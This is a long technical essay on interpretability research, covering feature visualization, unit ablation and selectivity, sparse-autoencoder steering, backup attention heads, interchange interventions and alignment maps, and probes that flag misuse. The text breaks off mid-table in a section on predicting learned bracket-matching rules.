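The program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels of the image x to raise the unit's activation a(x):

x_new = x + η ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) lists how strongly the activation responds to each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. In image networks, a "unit" usually means a channel. A channel applies the same small filter at every position, so the program raises the channel's activation over the whole image.

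Researchers use several constraints to keep the image from turning into noise. One penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. A third restricts the search to images that a separate model of real photographs can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which features came from the unit and which from the other model.

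The reason to optimise an image is that doing so can separate the features that activate a unit from those that only occur alongside them in photographs. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of baseballs, but whose optimised image suggests that it responds to stripes. Suppose the unit's activation is a = 2s, where s measures how much striped stitching an image contains, and let r measure how round the object is. Stitching and roundness occur together in photographs of baseballs, so a correlates with both. But changing r while holding s fixed does not change a, so optimising the image to increase a does not favour roundness.

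Changing an image's pixels and recomputing the activation is an intervention on the input, so it can separate the features that cause a unit to activate from those that merely appear alongside them in natural images. Constraints that favour realistic images partly undo this advantage. The stronger they are, the more they can reintroduce those accompanying features, a trade-off that *Feature Visualization* acknowledges.

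A single image may also show only one of several things that excite a unit. One optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. In a set of images optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that excited this unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that a single unit may not be the right thing to label.

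### Whether the images help people predict a unit

Someone who understands what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how a change to a photograph will affect it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image network.)

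Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a plain square hiding part of the picture. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

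The researchers compared five conditions:

- optimised images
- the photographs that most excite the unit
- a mixture of five such photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that matters most
- no reference images at all

Each participant saw only one condition, and the analysis used 50 people per condition who had passed checks for attention and understanding.

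People were right about 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with optimised images (the paper also gives 67%), and 66% to 67% with the three alternatives. They did significantly better with reference images than without them, but no kind of image was significantly better than another.

Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort does not explain the small gain. Some rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well as people with pictures. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hides the least varied pixels.

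These results show that people who look at optimised images predict this kind of change only slightly better than people who see no images, and no better than people who look at ordinary photographs. So a reader's sense of having understood a unit from its picture is weak evidence that they have understood it.

Each trial had a right answer, which the researchers found by computing the network's response, so the experiment does not show that units lack definite causes. The optimised images may also contain extra information that people failed to extract. The test images were photographs, which may have made them easier to match with other photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover a texture that spreads over the whole picture.

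Accuracy also varied widely between units. People did well on a few, including one that seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but were close to chance on most. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit's activation.

### Whether the network processes the images like photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on human judgement. An image optimised to excite a cat-detecting unit should also excite many of the earlier units that photographs of cats excite, such as those for fur or paws. If it does not, it excites the cat unit by a different route through the network.

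They applied the check to the last layer of Inception-V1, an image network, where each unit corresponds to a known class. For each earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images, and put the result on a common scale:

score = (S_optimised − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

S_optimised is the similarity between optimised images and photographs of the same class, S_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and S_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means an optimised image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as much as two photographs of cats resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

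The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the check supports. An image that perfectly isolated one cause of a unit's activation would lack the backgrounds and other details that photographs of a class share, so it ought to score below 1. It could also correctly show something that excites the unit, even if photographs usually excite it in another way. But a score near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, is a serious problem for anyone who sees fur in the picture and concludes that the network recognises real cats by their fur. The check covered only last-layer units, so the score may differ for units deeper inside the network.

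Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its pictures misleading.

### What the strongest response leaves open

Even a perfect picture of what excites a unit most says little about how the unit responds to everything else. Take two units that each compute a weighted sum of two pixels:

| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Unit A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
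| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units respond most to (1, 1) and least to (0, 0), with the same values at each, so activation maximisation would give them identical pictures even though one responds almost entirely to the first pixel and the other to the second.

Geirhos and colleagues generalise this. Suppose a person knows which images give a unit f its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and also knows those two values. The person could predict the activation for any other image by always guessing the midpoint, and would never be wrong by more than

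(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image will put the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. This holds even if the person knows that f is convex, or that it is linear as in the table. A guarantee is possible only in very restricted cases, such as when f is a linear function of a single number. If the person knows that f changes slowly enough as the image changes, they can at least tell which extreme is closer.

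These worst-case results show that predicting a unit's behaviour from its picture requires further assumptions about the unit. They do not show how often pictures of trained units mislead readers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit.

### The dispute over selective units

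Research on how units affect the output has often concentrated on selective units, which respond much more to one class of input than to others. These units are the easiest to label from a picture, but they are not necessarily the most important.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind. They measured a unit's selectivity by

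selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

They then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

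Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on selective units or on activation maximisation "may be misleading". But they tested selectivity only for whole classes, such as cats, and said it was unclear whether their results would extend to selectivity for features, such as fur. Many of the best-known pictures of units show features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

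The two kinds of result are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If accuracy on one class out of 365 falls by 50 percentage points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But removing more selective units tended to lower accuracy more on the class most affected.

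With 365 classes, removing a unit could greatly lower accuracy on one of them by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, meaning random combinations of units. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. They also identified the units that mattered most for a given class. Removing five of these lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect.

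A picture of a bed is a reasonable clue that the unit matters for recognising bedrooms, but confirming it takes an ablation. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a unit's selectivity which class the unit would affect most. It was right only 38% of the time, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removing single units cannot settle whether selective units matter to a network. If several units carry the same information, removing one may do no damage even though the information is essential. A trained network has also adapted to having all its units, so removing some cannot show whether it needed to develop selective ones.

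They changed the training instead. A network's weights normally adjust to reduce its classification error. Leavitt and Morcos made the network minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

Training penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as at 0.35. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and at the strongest setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

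The penalty could have caused selectivity to spread over combinations of units instead of disappearing. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers before the output, where they stayed about as selective as before. Near the output, the networks may therefore still have separated the classes along particular directions without depending on selective units.

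In a later paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the selectivity of single units may be a misleading guide to how networks work. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that image classifiers can do well without selective units. They do not show that selective units have no effect in a network that has them. The bed unit, for example, mattered for recognising bedrooms in its own network, even if another network could recognise them without such a unit.

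### Input features and output features

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue for language models. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, then often steer the model with it and expect the output to match the label. But one set of the autoencoder's weights determines when a feature is active, and another determines what the feature adds to the activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the first set as detecting and the second as generating. Texts that activate a feature are evidence mainly about the detecting weights.

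*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the model's output. The method starts with a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would most promote if the model converted it straight into a prediction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list.

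To calculate the *output score*, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They find the token on the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost 0, so the score is roughly the probability gained.

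One feature in layer 8 of the model Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did not bring the concept into the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of words for hair. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

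Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers scored low on both but may still be useful. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change which parts of the text the model attends to without matching any recognisable word in the input or output.

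Selecting features by output score improved steering. Steered texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list across all sampled features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. The improvement is partly a result of how the test was designed, because the output score and the measure of success both count words from the same list.

A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is more independent. It grades whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions:

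| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as first reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain over the result first reported. Compared with their own rerun, selecting features by output score multiplied the result by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Selection still helped at both layers, so what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it will steer. Asking the model in the prompt worked much better than steering with any of the features.

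### Ranking features by their activations

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) examined methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted output, such as polite and abusive text, and use the highest-ranked ones.

Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. They did this 32 times for each method, and some of the new sets steered better than the original top 100, though with 32 attempts a few might do so by chance. Using more features also stopped helping after a point and sometimes made steering worse, which should not happen if every highly ranked feature contributed.

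They suggest that sparse autoencoders often split one concept among several similar features, and that some of these rank low even though they steer well. They therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. For one method on Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. But across two models, three tasks and four methods, 19 of the 24 gains were under 2 percentage points.

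The same experiment shows that ranking features by activation is useful for finding candidates, although it does not put them in the right order. Without steering, Llama-2-7B succeeded only 62.8% of the time, so the features chosen by this ranking already accounted for most of the improvement.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, in general, no score computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can determine what an intervention will do, so a better statistic would not solve the problem. Two models can have the same activations on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently when someone pushes the activations in a direction that never occurs on those prompts. The toy network had the same problem when its two hidden units were always equal.

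The missing information is in the later layers, and researchers can get it with the same calculus as activation maximisation. To build an image, a program calculates how a unit's activation responds to each pixel. To estimate what a feature does, it calculates how the output F responds to each activation h, and multiplies that by the planned change Δ:

estimated effect = average of Δ · ∇F(h)

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes on four language models. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the estimate got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probes in 17% to 35%. The probes fell below 50% partly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They often predicted no effect for features that were active earlier, which the researchers counted as wrong.

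In one example, which the researchers chose because it shows the contrast clearly, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. An activation-based method ranked one feature first, yet ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The estimate was close to both results, but it is reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half the estimated effect in most cases.

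## What interventions add and what they leave undecided

If ablating part of a network changes its output, the output depends on that part for the inputs and replacement value tested. A map cannot show this. Researchers often ablate a circuit, a set of components they credit with some behaviour. As in the refusal example, a successful ablation does not show that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

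An ablation with no effect establishes less, because the part may matter and still have a substitute.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a network computes y = h₁ OR h₂, which is 1 when at least one of the two units is on, and that both units are on for some input:

| Intervention | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove h₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
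| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removed two units one at a time would measure an effect of 0 each time and conclude that neither matters. But the two units together determine the output, and removing both has an effect of 1.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

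Switching units on as well as off can reveal effects that switching them off would miss. If y = h₁ OR h₂, switching off either unit when both are on leaves the output at 1, but switching on either unit when both are off changes the output from 0 to 1. If the rule were y = h₁ AND h₂, switching off either unit when both are on would change the output, but switching on just one when both are off would not. Mueller therefore recommends doing both, and searching over sets of components where possible. Testing every set is infeasible in a large model, since even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

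Exact OR cases may be rare in language models. Mueller notes that the effects of parts that act similarly usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference, and that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found a similar case, in which one component normally produces the effect and another takes over when the first is removed.

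### Backups in trained networks

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which the paper called the Hydra effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models from several families and of various sizes also compensated for the loss of single attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

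The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin by which the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed the original margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

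To find such backups, Gong and colleagues compute how much a component's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = (effect of removing it without the main heads) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

In the OR example, the growth for h₂ after removing h₁ is 1 − 0 = 1. In GPT-2 small, this measure ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the measure was not just responding to a damaged model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its single-ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to it. However, researchers can use the method only if they already know the main heads.

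Whether a backup belongs in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how the intact model chose "Mary" can leave out backups that were inactive, but someone who plans to remove a dangerous capability needs to include them.

Researchers cannot find a backup for every circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things in four models, removed them, and searched again. The second search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour, although it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

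Joint ablations are also easy to misread. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, removing two related features had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) interprets this as redundancy and concludes that each feature is sufficient by itself. But when features can substitute for each other, like inputs to an OR, the ratio rises above 1, as in GPT-2 small. We would expect a ratio below 1 if the features worked like an AND, or formed a chain that breaks when any link is removed. It could also arise if the features overlap, so that removing one already removes part of the other.

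### Effects that do not carry along a chain

Researchers often build a circuit link by link, by showing that A affects B and that B affects C. These two results don't establish that A affects C. Mueller illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), the hiker ducks (B), and the hiker lives (C). The hiker ducks because of the boulder and lives because of ducking, but would also have lived without the boulder.

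A network can do the same. Let a be 1 when there is a boulder, let b = a record whether the hiker ducks, and let the output be y = 1 − max(0, a − b), which is 1 if the hiker lives:

| | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boulder, with b set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing a changes b, and changing b alone changes y, but changing a does not change y. The boulder directly threatens the hiker's survival but also prompts the hiker to duck, and these two effects on survival cancel out.

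If A affects B and B affects C, it is safe to infer that A affects C if every path from A to C runs through B and A can put B into any of its possible states. Single units and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, because information can take many routes around them. A model's whole residual stream comes closer, but it is too large to serve as an explanation. Mueller advises treating each link in a circuit as a claim about only the two parts it connects.

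Keeping only the parts that affect the output would avoid the false inference but would leave gaps in the explanation. An earlier study traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the published circuit fed into this feature. Mueller searched for components that affect the feature, whether or not they affect the final answer, and found a plausible series of steps: features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Such searches also turn up many minor influences, including in this case a feature for citation markers.

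### Activations that no input produces

Interventions can also put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Suppose the activations of two units always lie on a circle of radius 1. Copying the first activation from the point (1, 0) into a run at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates like this must eventually leave the region where the network's activations naturally lie, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measured departures in trained models with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

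Some departures do no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer computes exactly what it would have computed anyway.

Others can make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
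u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)  
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is a common way to choose a steering direction:

| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
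| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works on both inputs, but for the first it works only through u₃, which is never active on a natural input of either class. A researcher who saw only the outputs would take the steering's success as confirmation that the network normally recognises class A this way.

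An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so testing an intervention in one context can miss them. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When that number is below 0.75, the steered input is classified as A, as intended. Above 0.75 it is classified as C, although natural inputs are never classified as C while the number is below 1.

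Their proposed remedy applies when researchers train a method to find which directions to change. It adds a penalty for moving far from natural activations. If ĥ is the vector after the intervention, and h_CL is the average over natural inputs that really have the properties the intervention is meant to produce, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where the second term rewards vectors that point the same way. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial task, it also produced directions that worked better on classes not used to find them. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of triggering a hidden pathway but does not remove it. They also have no general test for which departures are harmful,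 since that depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

Using natural values as replacements has its own risk, because they can carry information about the input. *FlyHack* (2026) looked for small circuits in models of a fly's visual system with 604 connections. A set of connections passed if it reproduced the full model's response to at least six of eight video clips with all other connections ablated. When the researchers set the other connections to zero, sets chosen by ranking connections on their individual effects needed a median of 320 connections to pass. When they instead replaced the others with their average for the same clip, 16 of 20 searches found a passing set, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the model's eye to its output. The averages had carried information about the clip, so the sets could pass without transmitting it.

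### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even clean interventions may not single out one explanation. To test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, researchers usually replace some of the network's activations with those from a second input. They then check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable took its value from that input. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

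Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied such tests to networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR. The researchers looked for sets of units that could stand for the intermediate steps of two different XOR algorithms. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

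They also searched in the other direction, first listing every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself and then working out what its units might mean. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Many of these circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, so the totals may overstate the number of truly different explanations. But the perfect scores for two rival algorithms don't depend on this count.

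Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. The researchers could not search a realistic network completely, but in one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

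### Unrestricted alignment maps

The searches in these small networks matched variables to whole units. In larger models, researchers usually assume that a variable is spread over many units, so they first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function from the activations to new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between runs and convert back with φ⁻¹. They train φ so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

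Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, this test can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
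- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activations, φ can in effect act as a lookup table from those activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to give each input distinct activations and convert the final activations into an answer.

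Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice, using sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The untrained-network control that Méloux and colleagues applied to probes can therefore expose misleading interventions too.

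### Restricting the maps

Philosophers have long known that almost any object computes almost anything if we can freely choose which physical states stand for which steps of a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that loose rules for matching a system to an algorithm allow too many claims about what the system represents. They argue that the choice of rules is best considered together with how well an explanation predicts and generalises.

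The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-weight version of Pythia was trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. But a linear map can find only what the network represents linearly, so the restriction requires an assumption about how the network represents information. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy.

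Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Imagine a network with one unit, n, that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural (plural if n is positive), and another, g, that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing. The map uses the coordinates z = g + n and w = g − n. A researcher copies z between runs on "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter":

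| Run | g | n | z | w | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Singular |
| "woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Singular |
| "man", with z from "woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Plural |
| "woman", with z from "man" | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 | Singular |

Copying z from "woman" makes the verb plural, and copying it from "man" makes it singular, because the intervention reads gender from one unit and writes it to another. Gender therefore only appears to control the verb. The researchers call this a parasite feature. They trained a linear map that had the same effect in the language model Pythia-1B, where no one would expect gender to control whether a verb is plural.

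A more plausible claim failed in the same way. It was that Llama-3.1-8B might add 27 and 64 as people do, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. The researchers learned a map that let them switch the carry off, so that the model tended to answer 81 instead of 91. But when they ablated the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. Changing the two directions was therefore enough to change the answer, even though they were hardly necessary for getting it right. As the researchers acknowledge, a backup mechanism could have made up for the ablated directions, so the result is strong evidence against the carry claim but not proof.

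For further evidence, the researchers moved the activations around the plane of those two directions and plotted the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, at right angles to it. When they repeated this for a real dependence, that of a verb's form on whether its subject is singular or plural, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the output.

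### New inputs and surviving explanations

Testing a map on inputs unlike those used to learn it can also reveal when the map is performing the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that a flexible map learned on one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one that generalises. But new sentences alone are not always enough for this test. The same flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, and the parasite features also worked on sentences held back from training.

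When several explanations still pass the tests, researchers can report all of them. In the OR example, removing one unit at a time leaves at least two possible rules, "h₁ OR h₂" and "always 1". Reporting both shows that the next experiment should remove both units, which would distinguish the rules. Joshi and colleagues say the proper conclusion from any experiment is a class of explanations that the evidence does not distinguish. Choosing the simplest explanation is a weak substitute for reporting the whole class. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one, and in their networks, simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

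Several explanations of a network may survive the interventions used to test them. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may accept any of these that works for that purpose, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This choice is reasonable if the surviving explanations agree about the situations that person cares about. However, two algorithms that agree on every swap tested so far may still disagree about the effect of an untested change.

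Interventions remain stronger evidence than pictures, because each one can rule out explanations that would produce the same picture. They also exposed many of the errors described here. Removing the backup heads showed that the main heads had mattered, and ablating the supposed carry directions showed that the model barely used them. How much an intervention rules out depends on the controls and on assumptions the researcher has to state, including which inputs were tested, what replaced the original activations and which maps were allowed.

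## When an association is enough

A claim about how a network works requires causal evidence, but researchers also study a network's internals to find ideas to test, predict what the network will do, or choose which of its outputs a person should check. An association can be enough for these purposes, provided it holds in the cases where people use it.

### Hypotheses, predictions and flags

A picture that suggests a wrong hypothesis wastes little more than a failed experiment. The ring of months led researchers to suspect that language models rotate around it, and testing that idea helped uncover the decimal addition in Llama. Even Joshi and colleagues, who argue for causal standards, accept that weaker evidence might be enough for exploration.

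A quantity can also predict the output without producing it, as h₂ did in the toy network with correlated inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a weaker case in language models. A signal shared between models predicted whether answers were correct, with an accuracy 3.2 percentage points higher than from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the signal changed only 1.5% of a model's answers.

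Flagging is a kind of prediction in which someone checks the result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind behind probes that detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. Pairing them with a language model prompted to judge the text gave the best results for the amount of computation used.

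Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are attempts at misuse, and a probe flags 9 of these along with 1% of the harmless conversations. About 100 of the 109 flagged conversations are then harmless. Blocking all 109 users would be unfair, but checking 109 conversations is much less work than checking 10,000. The attempt the probe missed is a bigger problem, because nobody will look at it. Misses can also become more common when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, and they had to design new kinds of probe.

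### Predicting which rule a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose prediction as a goal for interpretability in its own right. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

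| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Yes |
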